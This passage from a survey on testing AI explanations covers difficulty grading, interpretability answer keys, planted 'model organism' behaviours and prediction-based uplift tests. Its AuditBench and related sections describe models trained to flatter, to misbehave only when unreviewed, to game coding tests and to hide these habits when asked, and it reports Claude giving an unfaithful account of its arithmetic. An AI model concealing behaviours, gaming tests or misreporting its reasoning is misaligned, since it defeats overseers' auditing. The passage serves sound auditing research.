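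A third problem arises when testers measure difficulty by a model's confidence. Low confidence may mean that an item is hard, but it may also mean that its label is wrong or that the model lacks some piece of common sense. A single model's confidence can also be a poor guide to its ability, as Kordi and colleagues point out. The best-known comparison of explanations for easy and hard items graded difficulty this way.

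### Explaining easy and hard Winograd items

Saha, Hase and colleagues (2022), in *Are Hard Examples also Harder to Explain?*, used a dataset in the style of the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which the reader fills a blank with one of two options using common sense. They trained the language model RoBERTa on the dataset, recorded the probability it gave to the correct option after each pass through the data, and averaged these probabilities to get its confidence in each item. An item with probabilities of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95 would have a confidence of 0.85 and count as easy, while one with 0.4, 0.2 and 0.15 would have 0.25 and count as hard. They collected human explanations for the 500 easiest items, the 500 hardest, and 100 in the middle.

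In one of the hard items, someone takes a T-shirt and a sweater from a laundry basket on a hot day, and the question is which one they put on. Almost any adult can answer this. The items were therefore hard for RoBERTa rather than for people, and the study cannot show what happens when the reader doesn't know the answer.

People and GPT-3, then a leading language model, explained the correct answers with general if-then rules. For the T-shirt example, a person wrote that the cooler of two things will be chosen when it is hot outside. GPT-3 wrote, "If X is hot, then Y should be worn." Three raters compared the human and GPT-3 explanations for each of 100 easy and 100 hard test items, and for items of medium difficulty. They judged whether each explanation was grammatical, supported the answer and would apply to similar cases.

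GPT-3's explanations were about as grammatical as people's at every difficulty level. On easy items they supported the answer almost as well as the human explanations, but the human ones won more often on general applicability, by 20 percentage points. On hard items the human explanations led by 38 points on general applicability and 40 on support for the answer. When the human explanations were rated separately, their quality was slightly lower on hard items, where only about two-thirds applied acceptably to similar cases. Since their lead over GPT-3's still grew, GPT-3's explanations must have deteriorated more.

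The design avoided two of the problems above. Every explanation had the same format, and GPT-3 received the correct answer, so its explanations could not be worse simply because it had chosen the wrong option more often. But, as Saha and colleagues acknowledge, the study therefore measured how acceptable people found GPT-3's reasons for a given answer rather than how faithful they were. Raters also agreed less on hard items. Their agreement about support for the answer was 0.51 for easy items and 0.43 for hard ones, where 1 is perfect agreement.

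They also acknowledge that another model might have ranked the items differently, but think it very unlikely that RoBERTa's easiest items would be GPT-3's hardest. That is reasonable for the extremes of the ranking, but finer grades may not hold across models. In *RIDE*, difficulty scores based on 11 models from a single family, Qwen, poorly matched the accuracy of a wider group of models.

The result is now mainly of historical interest, since current models are far more capable than GPT-3 and no one seems to have published a repeat of the comparison with them. The nearest recent study is *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026), in which four models classified images and had to justify their answers in increasingly demanding ways. Average accuracy fell from 93.8% with no explanation to 90.1% when the models had to write formal logical statements. On pictures of textures, where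 the models were less accurate even without explanations, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 82.6%, a drop no larger than the average. The study varied the explanation, not the difficulty of individual items, so it cannot confirm or overturn the earlier finding. Its results still give testers a reason to measure a model's accuracy with the explanation already requested, because the request can change the answers.

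### GPQA and the shifting difficulty for models

GPQA illustrates how quickly a difficulty grade can go out of date. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* reports the scores from GPQA's release. On 448 questions, experts who had or were studying for a PhD in the subject scored 65%, or 74% excluding mistakes they recognised in retrospect. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, despite spending more than 30 minutes on average with free access to the web. Guessing would have given 25%. The questions were hard for non-experts both to solve and to check, since half an hour of searching was rarely enough to establish which option was right. GPT-4 scored 39%.

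Most reported scores now come from GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that the experts answered correctly but at most one of three non-experts did. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra. That score is self-reported, but Vals AI measured similar scores for other models, with 95.45% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 95.20% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because scores have reached the ceiling.

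The questions have therefore gone from hard to easy for leading models, but there is no reason to think they have become easier for an unaided lay reader. They still suit a study of how people use explanations of answers they cannot check. However, a tester repeating the original measurement would have to block AI tools, including the AI answers that search engines now display, because web access has changed since 2023.

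The difficulty grades for non-experts are also rough, because only three people tried each question. A question that half of all non-experts could answer would still have a 50% chance of qualifying for the Diamond set. Testers should retest the questions on their own users before calling them hard. They would also have to write easier four-option science questions, since the Diamond set contains none that most lay people can answer.

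A model that scores 96% on the 198 Diamond questions gets only about eight wrong, which is too few to measure overreliance. Some of those eight answers may be correct. A blog post from NYU estimates that up to 26% of the questions in GPQA's larger, unfiltered version may contain mistakes. The Diamond questions are more reliable because experts agreed on the answers, but an expert should still recheck each question on which a strong model disagrees with the official answer. Otherwise the study could count people as overreliant for accepting a correct answer.

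A tester could get more errors by using an older model. Vals AI's score of 53.79% for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o implies about 91 wrong answers. But the explanations would also come from the older model, and their flaws might be easier to spot than those in a current model's explanations. Collecting harder questions in the same format takes more work, but it lets the tester study the mistakes and explanations of the model that people will use. The tester can reuse the users' difficulty grades for the next model but has to measure that model's accuracy again.

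## Building test cases where the model reasons unlike a person

A tester cannot infer how a model does a task from how hard the task is for people. A model can answer an easy question correctly by a method that no person would use, and an explanation that describes the human method will look right even though it is false. To catch such an explanation, the tester needs cases where the model's method is unfamiliar to people but known to the tester. Researchers have obtained such cases by analysing trained models until they found out how the models worked, and by planting behaviours in models so that they knew the correct explanation from the start.

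### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analysed a small network that had learned to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 70 + 59 is 129, so the answer is 16. A person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more, but the network turns the numbers into angles and adds the angles.

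One can add numbers using a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks and a pointer that moves 14 marks for every unit. For 36 plus 59, the pointer starts at zero. The 36 moves it 504 marks, which is four full turns and 52 marks. The 59 moves it another 826 marks, which is seven full turns and 35 marks, so it stops at mark 87. Of the possible answers from 0 to 112, only 95 would take the pointer from zero to the same mark, so the answer is 95. Full turns don't change where the pointer stops, so the method also works for totals above 112 without subtracting anything.

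The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them using identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. Here *x* is 52/113 of a turn, or 165.7°, and *y* is 35/113 of a turn, or 111.5°. The cosine of their sum is (−0.969)(−0.367) − (0.248)(0.930) = 0.125, which is the cosine of 277.2°, the angle of mark 87. A similar identity gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the gap between that answer's angle and 277.2°. The gap for 95 is zero, so it gets the highest possible score, 1.

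One dial is not enough, because the wrong answer 87 would move the pointer to mark 88, next to the correct mark, and score 0.998. The network therefore uses five dials, whose pointers move 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 marks per unit, and adds their scores. If all five counted equally, the correct answer, 95, would score 5 and 87 only 1.40.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by changing the network. When they removed the five key frequencies (the dials) from its computation, it did no better than guessing, but removing all the other frequencies improved its performance slightly. Their formula also accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. This evidence is strong enough to use the network as an answer key for methods that describe internal activity, since a good method should find the five frequencies. The network isn't useful for testing feature attribution, because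 both input numbers matter however the network adds them.

The answer key applies only to one network at one stage of its training. Early on, the same network had memorised its training examples but failed on new ones. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also notes that networks trained with different settings can learn different mechanisms for this task, so a tester has to repeat the checks on each new network.

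### Adding by two paths

Language models also seem to add in unfamiliar ways. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as a helix, a circle stretched into a spiral, and proposed that they add by a method like the one above. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes how Meta's Llama 3.1 8B works out several remainders at once on separate circles. For 36 + 59, the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 would be 1, 0 and 5. The model uses the same mechanism to work out that six months after August is February, by computing 8 + 6 = 14. When the researchers altered the positions on the circles, the month in the model's answer changed. But they had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size, and Goodfire calls its account "compelling, but incomplete".

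Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a different method for addition. One path through the model estimates the total while another works out the last digit. For 36 + 59, the first path gives a total near 92. The second gives a last digit of 5, because the model has learned that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, these results give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

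When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. This explanation was plausible but unfaithful, because the model had not computed the answer that way. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing it. Asking people to predict the model's answer would not have exposed the mismatch, because carrying the 1 also gives 95.

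This account of Claude is less reliable as an answer key than the small network. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, that the tools may have introduced some of the method's findings, and that a prompt of a few dozen words takes a few hours to analyse. Using the account to grade a tool that traces internal activity also risks circularity, because the account came from the same kind of tool. Planting a behaviour avoids this problem and lets the tester choose the behaviour and make as many cases as the study needs.

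### Planting a rule

Researchers call a model with a planted behaviour a model organism, by analogy with the animals that biologists study in place of humans. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) made 720 of them for their paper *Pando*. Each takes ten labelled facts and makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a particular car.

They first sampled a rule for each model. A program picked one to four of the ten facts at random and built them into a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in yes or no. In one example, a model violates a safety policy when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

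Next they used 100,000 examples to train a copy of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, to follow the rule. They kept only the copies that followed it in more than 95% of validation cases. The training examples came in about 1,000 different wordings and the test used a new one, so a model could not succeed by relying on the wording.

They also controlled what each model would write when asked for its reasons. They trained a third of the models to state the true rule and another third to state a false rule based on entirely different facts, for example that the user was unauthorised, the request was complex and the user's trust score was low. The rest were not trained to explain their decisions.

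Finally, they gave an agent, a program built on a language model, ten random inputs and the model's decisions on them. Some agents also received one tool's output for the same inputs. The agent wrote the rule it inferred, and a second language model used that rule to predict the model's decisions on 90 new inputs. This tests simulatability. The baseline for a tool's uplift is the agent that saw only the ten inputs and decisions.

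The simplest tool starts the model's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and lets the model continue. Plain gradients and relevance patching (RelP) score each fact by its influence on the decision. The logit lens translates the network's activity at intermediate stages into words. A sparse autoencoder separates the activity into features, each with a description, and circuit tracing maps how such features affect one another.

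| What the agent saw besides the ten decisions | Models with no training in explanation | Models trained to state the true rule | Models trained to state a false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
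| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When a model stated its true rule, asking it for its reasons worked better than any tool that examined its internal activity. A study that used only such models and did not ask for their reasons might credit a tool with uplift that asking could have provided, a problem Zhong and colleagues call the elicitation confounder. When a model stated a false rule, the agent did slightly worse with the model's reasons than without them.

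RelP improved predictions by about four to six percentage points in all three groups. The logit lens, the sparse autoencoder and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. To find out why, Zhong and colleagues measured what the tools' scores depended on in the 80 car-buying models with no training in explanation. Whether a fact belonged to the rule accounted for an extra 55.5% of the variation in RelP's scores but only 2.3% for the logit lens. The logit lens scores depended much more on which fact was being scored. They might show that the input mentioned the car's colour, but not whether the colour affected the decision.

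RelP's advantage looks smaller against a simple baseline program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten decisions, without examining the model. The program scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three groups, about as good as plain gradients and, in the last group, almost as good as RelP. However, it relied on the fact that the rule was a decision tree, which nobody would know about an ordinary model.

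The difficulty of the rule mattered too. When a rule used one fact, the agent was right 94.4% of the time without any tool, which left little room for improvement. When a rule used four facts, every method scored between about 57% and 61%. That is little better than always giving the more common answer, which made up as much as 60% of a model's decisions. RelP still raised the agent's F1 score for naming the facts that mattered from 34.0 to 56.7, but ten examples were too few to show how the four facts combined. A tester who uses rules this complex should score how well the agent identifies the facts separately from how well it predicts the model's decisions.

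### Planting habits in a larger model

The agent in *Pando* knew which decision it had to predict, but someone auditing a real model may not know what to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) sets up this harder problem by planting 14 hidden behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model. One version flatters every user, another favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and a third gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

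The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, again using two methods. The weaker method used only examples of replies that revealed nothing. The stronger one, known as KTO, also used confessions as examples of what to avoid. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of preventing confessions produced 56 models.

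An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. It did best with black-box tools, which use only a model's input and output text. In the most successful of these tools, a helper model wrote the openings of many varied texts and the model under investigation continued them. This raised the success rate to 58.0%. When the agent had to write the openings itself, the tool was no better than chat, partly because the agent never used it in two-thirds of the investigations.

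White-box tools, which read or change a model's internal activity, helped with some models but never matched the best black-box tools. One of them steered the model towards honesty and cut the success rate to 22.3%, because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have and the agent followed false leads. Other tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. For example, one model had a planted habit of writing programs that passed specific tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder found features related to programming problems, but the agent only asked general questions about puzzles and code. A tool's output can therefore score well when tested directly and still not help the person or program using it.

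A white-box tool can look more valuable than it is if it is compared only with a weak alternative. One of the planted behaviours was scepticism about AI regulation. In models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, the agent identified it in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 of 16 with the helper-written openings.

Results also depended a lot on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, the agent's success rate was 51.3% on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% on models trained on conversations and given the stronger training. On that harder group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. The best tool succeeded mostly on models trained on documents, reaching 86.6% on those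 with the weaker training against confession. Models trained on documents had learned to continue texts about their own behaviour, so asking them to continue a text was likely to bring the behaviour out. A tool that works because it matches the training format may do much worse on a model that acquired the same behaviour another way.

### Why planted behaviours can be too easy to find

Developers usually plant a behaviour by narrow training, which means further training on a small set of examples that are all about the behaviour. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this can leave traces throughout a model. They ran a model on 10,000 passages of unrelated text before and after such training, and measured how its internal activity changed over the first few words of each passage. They averaged these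 changes and translated the result into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "Culinary".

An agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. But the agent had found a trace of the training data, not an explanation of any particular answer. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces appear because all the examples share a topic, which pushes the model towards that topic everywhere. When they removed this push, the model did worse on its training data and better on unrelated text. A habit learned from varied data might leave no such trace, and a tool that relies on one would then fail.

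Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters when the behaviour stays the same. They planted three harmless habits in small models: repeating false facts about cakes, favouring Italian food and mentioning submarines in any military discussion. They used seven training methods and two base models, and adjusted the training so that different versions showed the same habit about equally often. *AuditBench* doesn't control for this, so some of its models may be easier to investigate because they show their behaviour more often.

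Even with this control, the scores of white-box tools varied widely between versions, and the training method that made a habit easiest to find often differed between tools and between habits. Changing the order of the training examples made little difference, at least for the cake facts, so chance is unlikely to explain the variation.

The most realistic of the seven methods repeated one stage of a model's original training with the habit worked into the data. The resulting models were usually among the hardest to interpret. Distillation, which takes less compute, trains a fresh model on the replies of a model that already has the habit. Distilled models were similarly hard to interpret. Szablewski and colleagues tested both kinds of model with activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's internal activity. The oracles revealed the habit 41.1% of the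 time in directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in distilled ones. The difference may arise because the distilled models learned from natural replies rather than the artificial training examples.

There is no simple correction for the effects of narrow training. Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, Szablewski and colleagues found that mixing made the habit clearly harder to find in two cases, made it easier in two and made little difference in four. Their models were small and their habits harmless, so the size of these effects in larger models is unknown. The mixed results are still a good reason not to rank tools on models made in only one way.

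Narrow training can also make tools look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 of the *Pando* models. The models' scores on a test of general conversation had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's, and their step-by-step reasoning on maths problems had become easy to distinguish from the original's. Wang and colleagues retrained the models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which repaired much of the damage. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

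This weakens Zhong and colleagues' argument for their benchmark, which is that if tools fail on simple planted rules, real models will be even harder. Some of the failures may be due to damaged models. The evidence is a correlation and mainly concerns the logit lens, so it does not overturn the other results in *Pando*. But a tool's failure on a planted rule needs to be checked on an undamaged model before anyone dismisses the tool.

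### A checklist for planted behaviours

1. Verify the behaviour, both where it should appear and where it should not. Wang and colleagues trained medical models to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis in women, then tested them on cases with and without that detail about the patient. Suppose a model gave the diagnosis to 90% of the women and 85% of otherwise identical men. It would have learned to give the diagnosis to nearly everyone, and an explanation that mentioned the patient's sex would be mostly wrong. The tester should also check that the model can still hold a normal conversation. If it can't, one remedy is to average its weights with those of the original model, which repairs some of the damage but may weaken the behaviour.

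2. Include a control without the planted behaviour. The original model shows which oddities were there before the training. A second control, trained on similar data without the hidden rule, shows what the training itself changed. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five models to misbehave only when told that nobody would review their replies, for example by leaving out warnings about danger. They also trained five matching controls to behave well in every situation. Ten prompting techniques drew out the bad behaviour equally often from both sets, so an investigator without the controls could have mistaken these replies for evidence of the hidden rule. The control also matters for tests on naturally occurring behaviour, where there is no planted rule to serve as an answer key.

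3. Compare each explanation method with a black-box baseline. The baseline should have the same number of queries and should include asking the model for its reasons. For open-ended investigations, it should also include a helper model that writes varied prompts. If the planted rules all have the same form, a simple program that knows the form is a useful extra comparison.

4. Vary the training method. The tester should plant the same behaviour in at least two ways, make sure that both versions show it about equally often, and report the results separately. A distilled version is a cheap way to add a harder case. It is also worth checking whether an investigator can spot the behaviour from a few ordinary replies. Szablewski and colleagues left some of their submarine models out of the main results because an investigator often could.

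5. Include rules that no person would guess. Flattery is a well-known fault of language models, so an investigator with ten guesses might name it without learning anything from the model. The random rules in *Pando* are much harder to guess. In the earlier example of a model that advises home carers about medicines, a tester could train a version for the study to answer "unsafe" whenever the two names begin with the same letter. Before showing any explanations, the tester should ask some participants to predict its answers. If they already predict well, the rule is too close to common sense. The tester can then plant a familiar rule as well, such as answering "unsafe" when both medicines contain paracetamol, to find out whether people accept a correct explanation less readily when it is strange.

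## Testing an explanation by what it predicts

A tester who plants a behaviour in a model can check explanations against it, but this works only for a model trained specially for the test. Nobody knows the true reason for most of an ordinary model's answers, so there is nothing to compare an explanation with. The tester can still test whether the explanation helps someone predict what the model will do.

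Prediction tests suit hard tasks because the tester needs to know only the model's answer, not the right one. If the model wrongly answers that two medicines are safe to combine, the correct prediction is "safe". Explanations can also improve predictions more on hard tasks. Participants in González and colleagues' study evidently predicted the model's answers by working out their own, and this method is less reliable when the question is hard.

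### Calculating uplift

Suppose observers see a model's answer to one input and then predict its answer to an edited version, *x′*. Let *g(x′)* be the model's actual answer, *h₁(x′)* the prediction of observers who have seen an explanation, and *h₀(x′)* the prediction of similar observers who have not. The uplift in simulatability is the difference between the two groups' accuracy:

uplift = P(*h₁(x′)* = *g(x′)*) − P(*h₀(x′)* = *g(x′)*)

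P is the probability that a prediction matches the model's answer. The correct answer, *f(x′)*, does not appear in the formula.

In the example of the model that advises home carers about medicines, again with invented numbers, the tester edits 100 questions, for instance by changing a dose or replacing a medicine, and runs the model on the edited versions. One group of carers sees the original questions and answers and predicts 64% of the new answers correctly. A second group also sees the model's written reasons and predicts 76% correctly. The uplift is 12 percentage points. Since the first group was wrong 36% of the time, the reasons removed a third of the errors. The tester scores the predictions against the model's actual answers, so no pharmacist has to decide whether the combinations are safe.

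It is better to choose edits so that about half of them change the model's answer. If 90% of the edits left it unchanged, carers could score 90% by repeating the original answer, and the reasons could add little. The tester should also run the model several times on each edited question because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, a language model's answers and explanations can both vary between runs.

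### People predicting an image classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested heat maps by asking people to predict a model's answers. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the results of the 723 who passed their attention checks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Some participants saw only the images and answers while they studied, and others also saw heat maps from one of six methods. A control group saw maps that marked the most eye-catching parts of each image and had nothing to do with the model.

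The researchers used three tasks. In the first, a model used the background of a picture to tell wolves from huskies. In the second, a model sorted leaves into two plant families that lay people cannot usually tell apart. The researchers chose families that differ in details such as veins and edges rather than overall shape, so participants would be unlikely to work out the difference unaided. The third task used pictures of red foxes and kit foxes that a standard image classifier often confused. For the wolves and the foxes, half of the model's answers were wrong, so participants who simply named the animal would score no more than 50%.

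The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three tests.

| What participants saw while studying | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heat map | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Control map | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Plain gradients | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Gradients multiplied by the input | 65.7 | 79.6 | 56.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
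| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Occlusion | 74.9 | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| GradCAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

GradCAM had an uplift of 20.9 percentage points on the wolves and huskies. Occlusion, which covers parts of the image to see how the output changes, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, also helped significantly. On the leaves, only plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly, with uplifts of 8 to 10 points. Colin and colleagues suggest that GradCAM's blurry maps show large features such as a snowy background well, while plain gradients are better for fine details such as veins. A method that did well on backgrounds may therefore not be a good choice for X-rays.

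The maps taught participants something useful in the leaf task, but it may have been about leaves rather than about the model. The researchers did not control for prior knowledge on this task, because they did not expect lay people to have any. But if the model was usually right, participants who learned to tell the two families apart during the study would also have predicted its answers well. Including many of the model's mistakes in the test would help show which they had learned.

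None of the methods helped with the foxes. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so the scores below 59.9% do not show that the maps did harm. The researchers think the maps failed because they show which parts of an image the model used but not which features of those parts. A map can highlight the ears of both kinds of fox without showing whether the model responded to their width, shape or colour. Consistent with this, heat maps were less useful when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked alike. This correlation covers only three tasks, but it gives testers a reason to try another form of explanation when two classes differ only in fine detail.

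Scores on a deletion test of faithfulness did not predict which methods would help people. If anything, the methods that scored best helped slightly less.

The paper reports its results as ratios, so GradCAM's score on the wolves is 82.5/61.6 = 1.34. A ratio makes the same gain look larger when the baseline is low. An improvement from 20% to 30% gives a ratio of 1.5, while one from 80% to 90% gives 1.13, although both add 10 points. The table avoids this problem by giving both accuracies.

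### Predicting from written explanations

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test of written explanations based on follow-up questions. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the model also to answer that pork belly is hard to find there, but it answered that it is not. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it misled the reader about the model.

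The researchers had language models write follow-up questions for each explanation. Human annotators then recorded the answer the explanation implied to each question, leaving out questions where it implied none. The explanation's precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the model being explained gave the implied answer. Generality measures how varied those questions are, since an explanation that applies to only a few similar questions can be precise without being very informative.

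On yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, precision was 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. These figures don't measure uplift, because nobody predicted the answers without the explanations. Precision was almost uncorrelated with how plausible people found the explanations (0.012, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Unreliable ratings can't fully explain this, since the annotators' plausibility ratings correlated with one another at 0.388.

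The measured precision of explanations was higher on the task that the models got wrong more often. The models answered 75.9% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, and precision was 79.8%. On questions about which of two replies people prefer, they were right 66.7% of the time, and precision was 89.0%. The comparison is imperfect because people made the predictions for the first task and GPT-4 made them for the second. The result is still a reason not to assume that a model's behaviour is hard to predict wherever the model is often wrong.

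### Finding behaviour to explain

Most prediction tests use questions from a benchmark or hints that the tester has placed in the prompt. CHIVE, which Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) present in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looks for unexpected behaviour in more ordinary use. It works in four steps:

1. The model under study responds 30 times to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
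2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time. For each one it writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single response.
3. An agent makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, collects 30 new responses to each edited version, and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
4. A language model acting as a judge scores how well these experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers keep the investigations with high scores.

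A user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain a program containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. With 10 and 2, the rounded result is between 0 and 9, so the function returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma wrongly gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. With the names "upper" and "lower", it appeared about 57% of the time. Removing the rest of the program made little difference, so the surrounding code was not the cause. The explanation is that Gemma relied on names that suggest a range instead of following the arithmetic.

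The researchers turn the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour. A claim is true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed it by at most 15. The researchers discard edits that fall between the two limits. Renaming the parameters changed the rate by 83 points, so the claim that this edit would change the behaviour is true.

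The gap protects against chance results. Suppose an edit has no effect on a behaviour that occurs half the time. Two sets of 30 responses will differ by more than 15 percentage points about a quarter of the time, but by at least 50 points less than once in 1,000 comparisons. The test may therefore exclude an edit that has no effect, but it is very unlikely to count it as a true claim.

This kind of investigation costs about $2 in fees for the investigating model. The true and false labels come from running the model under study, so they do not depend on whether the investigator's explanation is right.

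### Three tools without uplift

Karvonen and colleagues used 1,294 claims about Gemma to test three tools that read a model's internal activity: activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes the activity in sentences. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true, once with the conversation alone and once with up to five uses of a tool.

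The scores below are AUROC values, which give the probability that the predictor rated a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| What the predictor saw | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
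| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini clearly worse. The researchers found no improvement with a second model, Qwen3-8B, either. Allowing more tool calls did not help, and neither did an overnight search for better instructions.

The tools' output described the conversation but rarely identified what in it affected the behaviour. In one analysis, the edit had changed the behaviour for 479 claims, and the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link for only three of them (0.6%). Weaker hints appeared for 47% of these claims and for 30% of the claims where the edit had made no real difference, but adding these hints to predictions based on the conversation alone raised the AUROC by just 0.001.

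Some of the tool's output did help the predictor. Gemma had recommended a model that cannot write text as the best choice for a chatbot. The predictor first gave a 50% probability that adding a requirement to reply in natural language would change this recommendation. It lowered its estimate to 25% because the tool's descriptions never mentioned the difference between models that can write text and models that can't. This was closer to the result, since the edit made no real difference.

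In another case, a user asked about the goals that streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect. Across all the claims, the natural-language autoencoder made the predictor more likely to say that an edit would have no effect. The predictor's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% when the edit had no effect and fell from 73% to 63% when it had one.

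These tools have done better on models with planted behaviours, where the planted material can stand out because nothing in the prompt explains it. In CHIVE, the cause is usually in the prompt, which the predictor can already read.

### Training explanations to be predictive

If a program can score explanations by what they predict, developers can also train a model to write explanations that score higher. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded a model when its reasoning helped a second model, the simulator, predict its answer to an edited question. Their baseline was a simulator that saw the model's original answer but not its reasoning.

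In one setting, the edit removed a cue from the original question, such as a professor's opinion about the answer. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator at first recognised 12% of the cases where the cue had changed the answer. After training, it recognised 87%, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases. The model still followed such cues, but its reasoning now made this explicit.

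The gains were much smaller when the edits were more varied, such as asking the same question about something else. On the questions about sentences, prediction accuracy rose by about two points. On two other sets of questions, accuracy also rose for the simulator that was not given the reasoning, because the model's answers had become more consistent. Without that simulator as a baseline, the researchers might have attributed the improvement to the reasoning.

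Training on one kind of edit did not carry over to the other. Even among cues, training worked much better for those in favour of an answer than for those against one. On a scale that combines detection and false alarms, scores rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against. A developer who trains on a prediction test therefore needs to evaluate the model on a different kind of edit. Otherwise, the score may only show that the model has learned to mention certain cues.

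Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE's data to train two models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour, and both came close to Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy on new cases. This ability does not seem to come from special access to their own workings, because a different model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour just as well.

### Leaks, strong predictors and selected cases

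An explanation can raise prediction accuracy by giving away the answer. If a heat map had a green border whenever the model labelled an image "wolf", anyone who saw the map could predict that answer perfectly without learning how the model recognises wolves. Colin and colleagues prevented this by hiding the maps during the tests. Asking about edited inputs also helps, because the model's original answer may no longer apply. In CHIVE, the researchers allowed only tools that read the model's activity, because a tool that could edit the prompt would reveal the answer by rerunning the experiment.

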